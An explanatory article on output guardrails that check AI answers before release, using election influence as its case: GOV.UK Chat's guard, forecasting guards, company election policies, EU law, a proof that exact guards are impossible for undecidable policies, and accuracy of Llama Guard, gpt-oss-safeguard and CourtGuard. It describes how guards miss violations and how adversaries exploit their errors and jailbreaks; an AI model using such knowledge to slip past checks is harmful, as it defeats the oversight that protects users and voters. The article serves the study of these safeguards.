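# Guardrail models that check AI answers for harmful effects such as election influence

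## What is an output guardrail?

An output guardrail checks an answer from an AI model (the answering model) before the user sees it. It usually consists of a guard model, which judges the answer, and a rule for whether to release the answer, block it, or have it rewritten based on that judgement. Both models are typically large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply to instructions. In some systems the guard model is a second instance of the answering model with different instructions.

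The guardrails now in use mostly check for forbidden content, such as personal data or advice on breaking the law. Some researchers want more ambitious guardrails that block answers that would foreseeably change the world in a way the guardrail's owner has ruled out. This is hard to do for elections, because an answer can influence votes without containing anything objectionable. As of December 2026, no published system appears to do this fully for elections, though parts of one exist, some in deployed products and others only as proposals.

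### From request to release

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short speech against a new local tax. The answering model drafts the speech, but the system sends the draft to the guard model before the user sees it, usually with the user's request and a description of what the owner forbids. If the guard model approves the draft, the user receives it unchanged and probably never learns that it was checked. If the guard model rejects it, the system can refuse with a stock message, substitute a safer reply, or return the draft to the answering model for revision and then check the new version.

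*SAFESHIELD* (2026), a research design for small language models, has a fairly typical output guardrail. It checks every response before delivery for disallowed material and, separately, for harmful meaning that explicit filtering rules might miss. If the system has retrieved documents, the guardrail also checks whether the response is faithful to them. It then samples several responses independently and treats disagreement among them as a sign of instability. It either releases the response or blocks it and substitutes a safe alternative. This decision does not depend on earlier verdicts, so a response is not judged more leniently because the request passed the input checks.

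### The safeguards around it

Developers rarely rely on this check alone. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), part of an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards so that the failure of one does less damage.

The earliest safeguard is training the answering model itself to decline certain requests. An output guardrail is meant to catch the bad drafts that the model produces when this training fails. Checks on the user's input also run before the model drafts an answer. They can stop a "jailbreak", an attempt to trick a model into producing something it should refuse, but they can't catch the bad answers that innocent questions sometimes produce, because they run before there is an answer to check.

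Account investigation comes last, after answers have gone out. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes recognisable versions of all these stages except the output check. Anthropic trains its Claude models to treat political viewpoints even-handedly and repeats this in standing instructions that accompany conversations on its website. It uses automated classifiers to look for signs of rule-breaking, and its threat intelligence team investigates coordinated abuse. Anthropic does not specify whether the classifiers hold back an answer or only flag the conversation, so its description is weak evidence about output guardrails in the strict sense.

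Investigators can look for patterns across many accounts and months of activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some were influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion or votes by deceptive means such as fake personas. By the time an investigator notices a pattern, however, the people running the operation already have the text.

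### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is an example of a live product with an output guardrail. It is a chatbot that answers questions about British government services using only guidance from the GOV.UK website. It officially launched in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. In the seven weeks before the launch, it handled more than 15,000 questions from over 7,800 people, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

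The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, an official record from October 2025, describes how the system handles a question. Ordinary pattern-matching code searches the question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects it if it finds any. A language model then sorts the question by type, so that greetings and requests for personal advice are handled differently from questions that official guidance can answer. The system searches an index of roughly 100,000 GOV.UK pages for relevant passages, and the language model uses them to write an answer. Another model call checks the answer, and the user receives it only if it passes. In that version, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did the sorting, answering and checking, which raises the question of whether a model can be trusted to check its own kind of work.

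The developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, describes the output check as "another call to the LLM" (large language model). The unwanted categories include personal information, advice on anything illegal, and political rhetoric. The guard model returns "false" if the answer is acceptable, or "true" with the numbers of the rules the answer broke, which the software translates into names. A separate check looks for jailbreaks in the user's question. The detailed rules come from a configuration file in a private repository, so outsiders cannot see how the service distinguishes, for example, explaining a tax policy from praising it.

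According to the design note *Output guardrails* (2024), the developers added the output check to their original plan after red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. The attacks exposed problems that the developers did not believe they could fix by rewording the answering model's instructions. They considered giving each rule its own model call. This would have been transparent and flexible, since each rule could use a different model, but slower and more expensive. A single call with all the rules in one prompt was cheaper and quicker, but staff would find it harder to see what had gone wrong, and a long, complicated prompt might itself cause failures. The developers also considered fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task. They expected it to be accurate, but it needed many examples and repeated retraining.

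They chose the single call, then to OpenAI's GPT-4o, partly to meet the deadline for a live pilot. In their tests, it had shown good accuracy at lower cost than separate calls. But they had done only preliminary work on fine-tuning, and noted that dropping fine-tuning would leave them without an evidence-based comparison. The choice was a sensible engineering compromise, but it doesn't prove that one call works better than several.

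The GOV.UK Chat team counted 508 jailbreak attempts across two public pilots with about 26,000 questions, and says its guardrails prevented every attempt (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). This result covers all the safeguards together, so it doesn't show how well the output check works on its own. It also excludes any attempts that nobody recognised. The team's engineers concede in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) that "no LLM application is completely foolproof".

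Checking answers also makes a chatbot less convenient to use. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average in the pilots, though the Government Digital Service attributes the slowness mainly to its choice of more powerful models. Users liked seeing the beginning of an answer while the model was still writing the rest, but offering this would require the team to redesign some of the guardrails. If a guard model needs the whole answer, the user will have read the opening before the check is finished.

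### Judging words and judging effects

GOV.UK Chat has a text-reading guard, a model that judges whether the words of a request or answer break a written policy. A forecasting guard would instead estimate how releasing the answer would change the probability of a stated harm.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed theoretical version of an output guardrail. It treats releasing an answer as an action with consequences, and compares the predicted chance of harm if the system releases the answer with the baseline chance if it withholds it. If release would raise the predicted risk too far above that baseline, the system abstains, meaning it withholds the answer. *The Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, gives the general form of the question for such a predictor: "Will taking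 this action cause harm to humans?"

This is a proposal, and the 2026 paper contains theorems and assumptions rather than test results. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the predictor's first planned use is as a guardrail, and that an early, rough version would probably not meet all the conditions the mathematics requires.

Three requests show how far apart the two kinds of guard can be.

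A text-reading guard should not flag the question "Where do I vote?" or a normal answer to it. Anthropic treats such questions as a proper use of its models and displays a banner that sends American users to a nonpartisan voting resource. A forecasting guard should also release a correct answer, since helping someone vote is not a harm. An answer that names the wrong polling place is worded just as innocently, so either kind of guard would need the correct address to catch the error.

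A policy against political rhetoric would probably allow an honest answer to "Who will win?", because an honest forecast is not propaganda. But a forecast can change the result it predicts. If a widely used chatbot told everyone that one candidate was certain to win, some of that candidate's supporters might stay at home. Bengio and colleagues discuss this problem in general terms as "performative prediction", and their design would have the predictor account for the effects of publishing a prediction. A single reply will have almost no effect on an election, but the same reply to tens of millions of people in the final week might have some.

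A campaign volunteer and someone running 200 fake accounts might both ask a model to "write 200 messages to undecided voters, each tailored to the recipient." Both could receive identical text, and every message could be polite and true. Anthropic forbids deceptive political campaigns but allows the creation of campaign content, so the wording alone doesn't determine whether the request breaks its rules. A guard that judges the text could catch the request if its policy banned tailored political messages in bulk, but it would also block the volunteer. A guard that forecasts effects would have to estimate who will receive the messages, whether they will work, and whether the guard's owner prohibits that kind of influence.

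*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026), a paper on the theory of such checks, formally defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. A given string is in the set or outside it, regardless of who asked for it or how many people will read it. This definition suits a guard that reads text. But an answer's effect on an election depends on the circumstances of its release, so it is not a property of the string.

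Forecasting is not necessarily better. Users can read a written rule about words, and a reviewer can apply it to the same text, whereas a forecast about voters may be wrong in ways that are hard to demonstrate. The argument for forecasting is that a rule about words cannot describe some harms, in elections and elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that makes healthy users vulnerable over many conversations, even though each turn looks acceptable. They also consider a single actor accumulating economic, computing or political resources, which could also happen through many answers that each seem reasonable.

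### Counting the mistakes

A guardrail can fail by releasing an answer it should have stopped, or by stopping one it should have released. In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot writes 1,000 answers on political subjects, 20 of which violate the owner's policy, and the guardrail handles them as follows.

| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail releases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating answers | 18 | 2 | 20 |
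| Acceptable answers | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of violating answers that the guardrail catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that it blocks or flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of blocked or flagged answers that violate the policy, here 18 of 67, or about 27%.

Precision is low, even though the other two figures look respectable, because acceptable answers outnumber violating ones by 49 to 1. Even with a small false positive rate, the guardrail blocks more acceptable answers than violating ones. If half of the 1,000 answers had been violations, the same recall and false positive rate would have given a precision of about 95%. Precision measured on a test set full of harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use, where such requests are presumably much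 rarer.

Recall and the false positive rate also have to be considered together, because a guard can achieve perfect recall by blocking everything, or avoid all false positives by blocking nothing. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* calls a guard "sound" if it blocks every forbidden output and "permissive" if it passes every permitted one. Real guards have to trade one against the other, and the right balance depends on the setting. In *Output guardrails*, the GOV.UK Chat developers worried most about false positives, which would make the service less useful, and accepted some missed violations because the first pilot was closed to the general public. The operator of a chatbot open to a whole electorate might reasonably accept more false positives in order to miss fewer violations.

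All three measures assume that someone can sort the answers into the table's two rows. If the rule is about words, people can do this by reading the answers, though they sometimes disagree. If the rule is about effects on an election, nobody can observe both the actual vote and the vote that would have happened without the answer. Before anyone tries to estimate the difference between the two, the guardrail's owner has to decide which differences count as violations.

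## Which influence on an election should a guardrail prohibit?

A guardrail that prohibited all influence on elections would block much of what a chatbot ought to do. Someone who learns that the polls close at eight, not seven, may vote after work instead of staying at home. Someone who reads a fair comparison of two candidates may switch from one to the other. Both answers can change votes, but hardly anyone would call either an abuse. Even accurate information can favour one party. For example, telling people the polling hours helps a party if most of those who didn't know them support it.

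Refusing to answer has effects too. If voters rely on a chatbot for polling hours, a refusal on election day may keep some of them from voting. Measuring an answer's effect against a refusal hides this harm, because it counts the refusal's effect as zero. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* argues more generally that withholding permitted information can cause harm, so a guardrail's owner can't assume that blocking too much is safe.

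Abuse is also a tiny part of chatbot use at election time. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on the company's consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke its election rules. Users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of conversations. More often they asked questions that could help them decide for themselves, such as where a candidate stood on an issue.

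There were roughly 255 election conversations for every violation. This ratio is very uncertain because the violations made up only about five conversations (0.002% of 250,000), and Anthropic could count only those its analysis recognised. Even so, a guardrail that blocked every answer capable of changing a vote would mostly block answers to ordinary civic questions. The guardrail's owner has to decide which influence is wrong, and can do so by forbidding certain kinds of content, conduct or effect.

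### Content, conduct and effect

A content rule concerns what the answer contains. It might forbid false polling dates, invented quotations from candidates, or praise for a party. GOV.UK Chat's ban on political rhetoric is one example. To apply a content rule, a guard model needs the answer's text and, if the rule depends on whether claims are true, a reliable source of facts.

Conduct rules forbid certain uses of the answer, such as posing as someone else, running fake personas, hiding who paid for a message, or sending messages in bulk. Applying them depends mostly on facts outside the text, namely who the user is, how many people will receive the message, and what those people will believe about its origin. Sometimes the request itself reveals a violation, as when a user asks for comments in the voices of fifty invented pensioners, but often it doesn't. Nobody has to measure votes to apply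 a conduct rule, because running a fake persona breaks the rule even if it persuades no one.

An effect rule forbids a change in the world, such as lower turnout in a district. To apply it, a guard has to predict the effects of releasing an answer, and the size of such effects is itself a research question.

An effect rule for elections also has to specify both the result and the means, and better forecasting would not change that. A candidate's loss of support is a harm if a forged recording caused it, but not if voters learned something true and unflattering. So a rule could prohibit answers that lower turnout by giving people the wrong date, but it should not prohibit every answer that leads fewer people to vote for the mayor.

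Many real rules mix the categories. For example, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids content or behaviour "designed to suppress voter turnout" through deception or intimidation. This rule names an effect, but something can violate it without lowering turnout, because a violation depends on the design and the means.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic forbid

OpenAI prohibits mass political persuasion, whether or not it is honest. Its formal policies ban political campaigning in general terms. Its help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines the term more narrowly, as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" that advocates, directly or by implication, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban covers campaign emails, texts, robocalls, social media posts and public-facing chatbots, and using OpenAI's tools to work out which voter should receive which message.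 These restrictions apply to everyone, not only to official campaigns.

Campaigns may still use OpenAI's products for work that a person directs, such as preparing internal memos, summarising polls, analysing data and drafting speeches or scripts for someone to deliver. The company says its limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. This is an argument for caution during a transition, but it doesn't imply that honest mass messaging is wrong in itself.

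In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) contrasts the company's formal policy against "any use" for campaigning with its apparent openness to some campaign work. A guard model with only the formal policy in its instructions might block a campaign's budget spreadsheet, but it should let the spreadsheet through if it also has the help article explaining the policy.

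OpenAI also has a rule that changes an output instead of refusing it. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company now responds to requests for images that depict election interference, or that may discourage voting, with cartoon-like illustrations. It does this so that viewers are less likely to mistake an imagined scene for documentary evidence, while still leaving room for social commentary. This comes close to a rule about effects, because OpenAI has identified a false belief that an image might cause and changes the feature most likely to cause it.

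In June 2024, Anthropic prohibited users from promoting a particular candidate, party, issue or position. In September 2025, rules on deceptive or disruptive uses and on the targeting of voters replaced this broad content rule. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) attributes the change to users' complaints that the old rule limited policy research, civic education and political writing.

Anthropic has since dropped the targeting rule as well. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the 2025 policy barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" and that its replacement does not. The new *Usage Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the US midterms.

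The current election section of Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids false or misleading information about candidates, parties, policies and voting procedures. It also forbids interference with voting systems, content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or election authority, and bulk automated messages to voters that hide their artificial origin. A separate section on deceptive campaigns covers fake personas, hidden sponsorship and networks of supposedly independent websites. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says that most of these restrictions already existed but were scattered across several sections. Neither section prohibits an honest message in favour of a candidate.

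These two companies don't represent the whole industry. In June 2026, Bernard found that Perplexity prohibited use for political campaigns, while xAI had no clear election policy.

### The 200 messages under both policies

The earlier request to "write 200 messages to undecided voters, each tailored to the recipient" illustrates the difference, and the table adds two variations.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
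|---|---|---|
| A volunteer wants 200 honest, tailored messages supporting a candidate | Prohibited | No specific ban, but rules on spam, privacy and concealed AI origin may apply |
| Someone wants the same 200 messages to post from fake accounts | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A volunteer wants one honest speech to deliver in person | Allowed | No specific ban |
| A volunteer wants 200 honest reminders to vote, naming no candidate or party | Probably outside the campaigning ban, unless the messages imply support | No specific ban, with the same conditions as the first request |

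Under OpenAI's rule, the volunteer's good faith makes no difference. The help article prohibits sending campaign messages tailored to particular people or groups, even if a person checks each one first. A guard that reads text could find most of the relevant facts in the request and the draft, namely that there are 200 messages, they support a candidate, and they address different voters. Smaller numbers might be harder to classify, because the article doesn't specify how many messages count as "scaled".

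Anthropic's rules treat the two users differently, which seems fairer but is harder for a guard to enforce. The user with fake accounts may not mention them, and has good reason to claim to be a volunteer. The rules aren't entirely clear about the volunteer either. If the volunteer pastes each message into an email and signs it, the wording leaves open whether those messages are "automated" and whether not mentioning AI amounts to concealing it.

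OpenAI's broader rule is easier to enforce from the text of an answer, but it also blocks legitimate campaigning. Anthropic's narrower rule matches the actual wrong more closely, but applying it requires facts that a guard model usually doesn't have when it must decide. Neither company can solve this by wording its policy more carefully. An owner who wants to allow the volunteer's campaigning and stop the fake accounts needs evidence from outside the answer, probably from account investigations.

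### What European law adds

The European Union's AI Act deals with election influence in two places. It bans certain manipulative techniques, and this ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It also allows "high-risk" systems but attaches extra duties to them.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or result is "materially distorting the behaviour" of people, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban therefore depends on both the technique and its effects, so it does not cover honest persuasion, however effective, or deception that is unlikely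 to cause significant harm.

An operator can break this rule by accident, because the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. But the law firm Freshfields, summarising the European Commission's guidance, notes that incidental manipulative behaviour may escape the ban under certain conditions. Its example of a deceptive technique is a chatbot that impersonates a user's friend or relative with a synthetic voice.

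The volunteer's 200 honest messages probably fall outside the ban, since tailoring a true message is not obviously a manipulative technique. The fake accounts involve deception, but a regulator would still have to establish the distorted decisions and the significant harm, and it is not obvious how to do that for a vote. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* criticizes the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) for lacking concrete examples and a direct focus on elections.

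Annex III of the EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The category excludes systems whose output doesn't reach voters directly, such as tools for organising a campaign's logistics. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between internal campaign work and messages to the public.

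Whether a system falls within this category depends more on its intended purpose than on its effect. A campaign's chatbot for persuading undecided voters would qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot probably would not, even if its answers changed more votes, because its provider doesn't intend it for that use. The original 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category. Providers therefore can't safely rely on the 2024 text alone to tell whether the duties apply to them yet.

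### Who should draw the line?

One practical reason to let companies write the rules is that they see misuse first and can respond quickly. Anthropic found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. About a month after it published these findings, its revised policy addressed such users by description. Few legislatures could act that quickly. A company may also reasonably refuse to let its product be used for political campaigning, just as a newspaper may decline political advertising.

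But a handful of private firms then decide what kind of political help citizens can get, and their rules differ. The honest volunteer is not allowed to use ChatGPT to write the 200 messages but is probably allowed to use Claude. Anthropic has rewritten its campaign rules twice since 2024, and voters had no say in either change. Companies also come under political pressure, which may lead them to choose the rule that causes them the least trouble. Bernard describes accusations from the American right that the companies' models are biased against conservative views, which are "bound to make any election-related efforts fraught".

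Legislators have the better claim to legitimacy. Voters can remove them, courts can review their laws, and one law can bind every company, including those with no election policy. But legislators are also candidates, so a governing party that defines "misleading" political speech sets the rules for a contest it hopes to win. Legislation is also slow, as the timetable for the EU's high-risk category shows.

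Election laws also don't always address what a model may write. OpenAI supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a US bill against knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. According to Bernard, neither this bill nor the other election bill OpenAI supports appears to place any burden on the companies whose models produce such content. Under such a law, companies would still have to write their own guardrail rules.

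Users' interests also matter, and they are easy to underrate. People can write a leaflet in a word processor without asking permission, and they know far more about their own purposes than a guard model can detect. They are also the ones harmed when a guardrail wrongly blocks political speech. The argument is strongest when the user is also the reader. An adult who wants a blunt opinion on which candidate better matches their views is mainly risking their own vote.

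The argument that users can choose to be persuaded by a chatbot is much weaker for the 200 messages, because the recipients haven't agreed to anything. A user can't make that choice for strangers, least of all while pretending to be 200 other people.

Legislators therefore seem best placed to define which kinds of voter deception are prohibited for everyone. Users should have most of the say over what they read themselves. Companies will have to decide the rest, including thresholds such as how many messages count as "scaled". It is reasonable to expect them to publish those choices and reconsider them when users object.

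*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* supports part of this. The paper separates justifying a policy from enforcing it, on the grounds that accurate enforcement cannot show that the policy was right. It also calls for named people with the information, time and authority to revise a bad rule. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this separation by stating that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". But the company now reserves the right to restrict an account when it suspects a violation. Rijo notes that the previous version of the policy required the company to have learned of one.

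### What a guard can enforce exactly

Even if everyone agreed on the rule, a guard model might be unable to enforce it without mistakes. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, published in November 2026 by Ahmed Amer, Loren Kinczel and Darrell Long, proves when a guard model can avoid all mistakes.

In the proof, an answer is a finite string of symbols and a policy is the set *B* of forbidden strings. A guard is any program that always finishes and returns either "block" or "pass". It is exact if it blocks every string in *B* and passes every other string that the answering model can produce. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given string belongs to *B*. If the answering model can produce any finite string, as the theorem assumes, then an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

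If an algorithm can decide the policy, the owner can use it as the guard. The converse also holds. Suppose that an exact guard exists and someone wants to know whether a string is forbidden. They can search through prompts and the model's possible random choices until they find a combination that produces the string. The search always succeeds because the model can produce every string. They then give the prompt and the string to the guard, whose verdict is correct by assumption. The search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy.

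If the policy is undecidable, every guard gets infinitely many strings wrong. If a guard made only finitely many errors, a programmer could add a list of corrections and obtain an exact guard, which the theorem rules out. A guard that catches every forbidden string must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones. A more capable language model used as the guard has the same limit because it is still a computer program.

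A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, because a program can search the text for them. Other policies are undecidable, such as one that forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one, or one that forbids computer programs that would ever perform a harmful action. To enforce the second in every case, the guard would have to solve the halting problem, which means determining for any program whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

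The theorem does not apply to deployed chatbots that have a maximum answer length. Such a chatbot has finitely many possible answers, so an exact guard exists in principle. It could be an enormous table that lists the right verdict for every answer. This is of little practical help to engineers, because nobody could compile the table by hand and, if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce the correct table for every length limit.

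The theorem also doesn't account for how often strings occur. A guard could be wrong about infinitely many strings that no user will ever see. For any policy and any fixed pattern of use, some guard catches every forbidden answer and blocks permitted ones as rarely as the owner likes. It approves only a long but finite list that covers nearly all the permitted answers users receive. The proof shows only that such a guard exists, and finding it may be very hard.

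Low average error does not protect against people who look for the guardrail's mistakes. In the paper's bound, if a share α of uses come from an adversary who obtains a forbidden answer with probability σ, and each such answer causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. As an invented example, if one use in 10,000 is adversarial and one in ten of those attempts succeeds, the guardrail would release about 1,000 forbidden answers to adversaries over 100 million uses, even if ordinary users never saw an error.

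Software elsewhere in the system can sometimes enforce a rule exactly, if the rule prohibits an action that the software can observe and block. Suppose a campaign connects a chatbot to an email tool, and the owner forbids sending political messages to more than 50 people. If every message goes through the tool and is reliably labeled as political or not, the software can count the recipients and refuse the fifty-first. This makes some rules about conduct much easier to enforce than rules about meaning. But the software can't determine whether an email is misleading, and it can't detect when the user copies the text and sends it from another account.

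Rules about effects on voters are harder still, though the theorem doesn't prove this. One of its corollaries concerns messages that lead a recipient to harmful actions, but it assumes the recipient can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Voters can't do this, and the authors state that the corollary "is not a theorem about persuasion."

Effects pose a more basic difficulty because they depend on the circumstances of release as well as on the text. A true but damaging story about a candidate may have no effect months before the vote but a large one on the last weekend of the campaign. The owner could try to classify the answer together with its circumstances, but a guard model has information about few of them. Even with full information, it could only estimate the probability of an effect, because people do not respond to messages in a fixed way.

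Since errors are unavoidable for many policies, Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule defined by meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate, a pattern of use and an adversary. For example, an election rule might require the guardrail to miss no more than 1 in 100 answers that give a wrong polling date and to block no more than 1 in 1,000 that give the correct one. The test would use questions from the month before the vote and give testers a week to defeat the guardrail. Anyone with the official election calendar could check whether a guardrail met that standard. Testers could not check a rule against answers that reduce turnout by a tenth of a percentage point, because they could not tell which answers had that effect.

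## How does a guard model judge the text of an answer?

Guards that read text are designed to enforce rules such as a ban on giving wrong polling dates. Some guards learn what to block from labelled examples during training. Others read a written policy each time they check an answer, which makes them easier to update but usually slower.

### Learning from labelled examples

Meta's original Llama Guard (2023) set the pattern for guards that learn from examples. Meta fine-tuned a general language model on requests and answers labeled for safety, which turned it into a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Llama Guard's list of hazards included violence, weapons and self-harm, but not elections.

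Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 14 hazard categories, which now include elections. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the developers built much of the training data from Llama models' responses to an existing collection of prompts, and added examples from people and from language models. They also included harmless requests that language models tend to refuse, so that the guard would learn not to flag them.

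To check an answer, software fills in a template that contains the list of forbidden categories, the conversation so far, and an instruction to assess only the last message. Meta's *Llama Guard 3* reproduces this template. The template must include the user's request because the request affects what the answer means. The guard then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories violated, such as S13 for elections.

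The guard also produces a score. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The score is the probability *p* that the guard's first token is "unsafe", and the guardrail blocks the answer if *p* is at least a threshold *τ*. An answer that scores 0.35 gets through when *τ* is 0.5 but not when it is 0.3. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable answers. In *OpenGuardrails* (2025), the operator can set the threshold and the active categories separately for each request, so a civic information service could be stricter in the week of a vote without retraining.

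The election category covers only "factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes", including the time, place or manner of voting. Telling someone that the polls close at nine when they close at eight is a violation. The category doesn't cover persuasion, so the 200 tailored messages to undecided voters would pass if they contained no false statements about voting, whether a volunteer or the owner of 200 fake accounts had asked for them. An invented quotation from a candidate also falls outside the category, although it might count as defamation if it was likely to damage the candidate's reputation. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model card for the 2025 successor, uses the same wording.

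The narrow category is still hard to enforce, because the guard needs accurate facts to apply it. Meta lists elections among the categories that may require up-to-date knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where such hazards matter a lot. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, gives Llama Guard 4's knowledge cutoff as August 2024. If a county has moved a polling station since then, the classifier won't have the new address unless someone puts it in the prompt. Training can enable it to flag typical falsehoods such as "vote by text message", but not to check where a particular voter should go this November.

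Meta's accuracy figures depend heavily on the test used. For English answers, Meta reported that Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 4%. It reported 69% and 11% for Llama Guard 4, but on a new test, where it says the newer model's recall was 4 percentage points higher than its predecessor's and its false positive rate 3 points lower. Llama Guard 3 must therefore have scored about 65% and 14% on that test. Because the same model missed 7% of violations on one of Meta's in-house tests and about 35% on another, neither figure is a safe guide to its accuracy on a different service. The newer figures also average 13 hazard categories with equal weight, so they are almost no help in judging accuracy on elections in particular.

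These classifiers are cheap to run. OpenRouter lists Llama Guard 4 at $0.18 per million tokens. If a check uses 1,500 tokens for the instructions, conversation and verdict, checking a million answers costs about $270.

### Reading a written policy

ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that voting rules vary by state and often by county, and can change between elections. Companies also change their own rules, as Anthropic has done with its campaign rules. A classifier trained on the old rules may need new examples and another round of training, possibly in the middle of a campaign. A guard that reads its policy when it checks an answer needs only an edit to that policy.

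OpenAI released such a guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. It comes in two sizes, and anyone can download and run it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples. The new models take both the policy and the text to check, write out their reasoning, and then give a verdict. They are versions of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts.

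OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends policies of about 400 to 600 tokens, or very roughly 300 to 450 words. The models can handle about 10,000 tokens, but a long policy may make their judgments less reliable, and putting several policies in one prompt lowers accuracy slightly. The operator of a national chatbot should therefore find out where the user votes and give the guard the election rules for that place, rather than the election law of all fifty states at once.

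OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models judged each text under several policies at once. The larger model got every policy right for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. The much bigger GPT-5 Thinking scored 43.2%, and the models OpenAI built the guards from scored about 32%. The measure is strict because a single wrong judgment makes the whole text count as a failure. A guard that judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 48% of the time.

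Most other tests of these guards report an F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is low if either is low. A guard with 90% recall and 27% precision has an F1 of about 41%. On ToxicChat, a public set of real requests to a chatbot, OpenAI measured an F1 of 79.9% for the smaller model. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 32% for the same model on 270 ToxicChat examples.

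The samples differed, and the two teams may not have asked the model to judge quite the same thing. They also gave it different policies. OpenAI wrote a short prompt for the test, while Suleymanov and colleagues describe the model's prompt as built around a standard industry list of hazards. The accuracy of a guard that reads a policy depends on both the model and the policy, so an election office can't assume that a good published score will hold under its own rules.

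OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. Training one makes sense for a rule that stays the same for years, but nobody will have that many examples for a voting rule that came into force last month.

### A debate about the policy

CourtGuard, which Suleymanov and colleagues designed in early 2026, extends the same idea and works with different underlying models. It splits the policy documents into passages and retrieves those most relevant to the answer. One instance of a language model then argues that the answer is dangerous, and another defends it. Both rely on the retrieved passages, and the debate normally lasts two rounds.

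A third instance acts as judge. It scores the answer from 1 to 3 for how badly it breaks the rules, and from 1 to 3 for how plausibly it could lead to real harm. A combined total of 2 or 3 means the answer is safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe. The harm score is a small step towards forecasting, since the judge has to consider how someone might use the answer. But the harm score is not an estimated probability, and none of the benchmarks checked what happened after someone used an answer.

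Across safety benchmarks, the best version of CourtGuard averaged 87% accuracy, compared with 82% for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard and 77% for Llama Guard 4. WildGuard, an older classifier trained on examples, reached 86%. CourtGuard's debate therefore added little accuracy over a well-trained classifier on familiar kinds of harm.

CourtGuard's advantage should be on unfamiliar rules. To test this, Suleymanov and colleagues replaced the safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and had CourtGuard judge 100 edits. CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard both got 90% right without further training, while an ordinary model without special training as a guard got 86%, a difference of only four edits. The result is decent evidence that a guard can apply a policy it wasn't trained on, but weak evidence that it needs a debate to do so.

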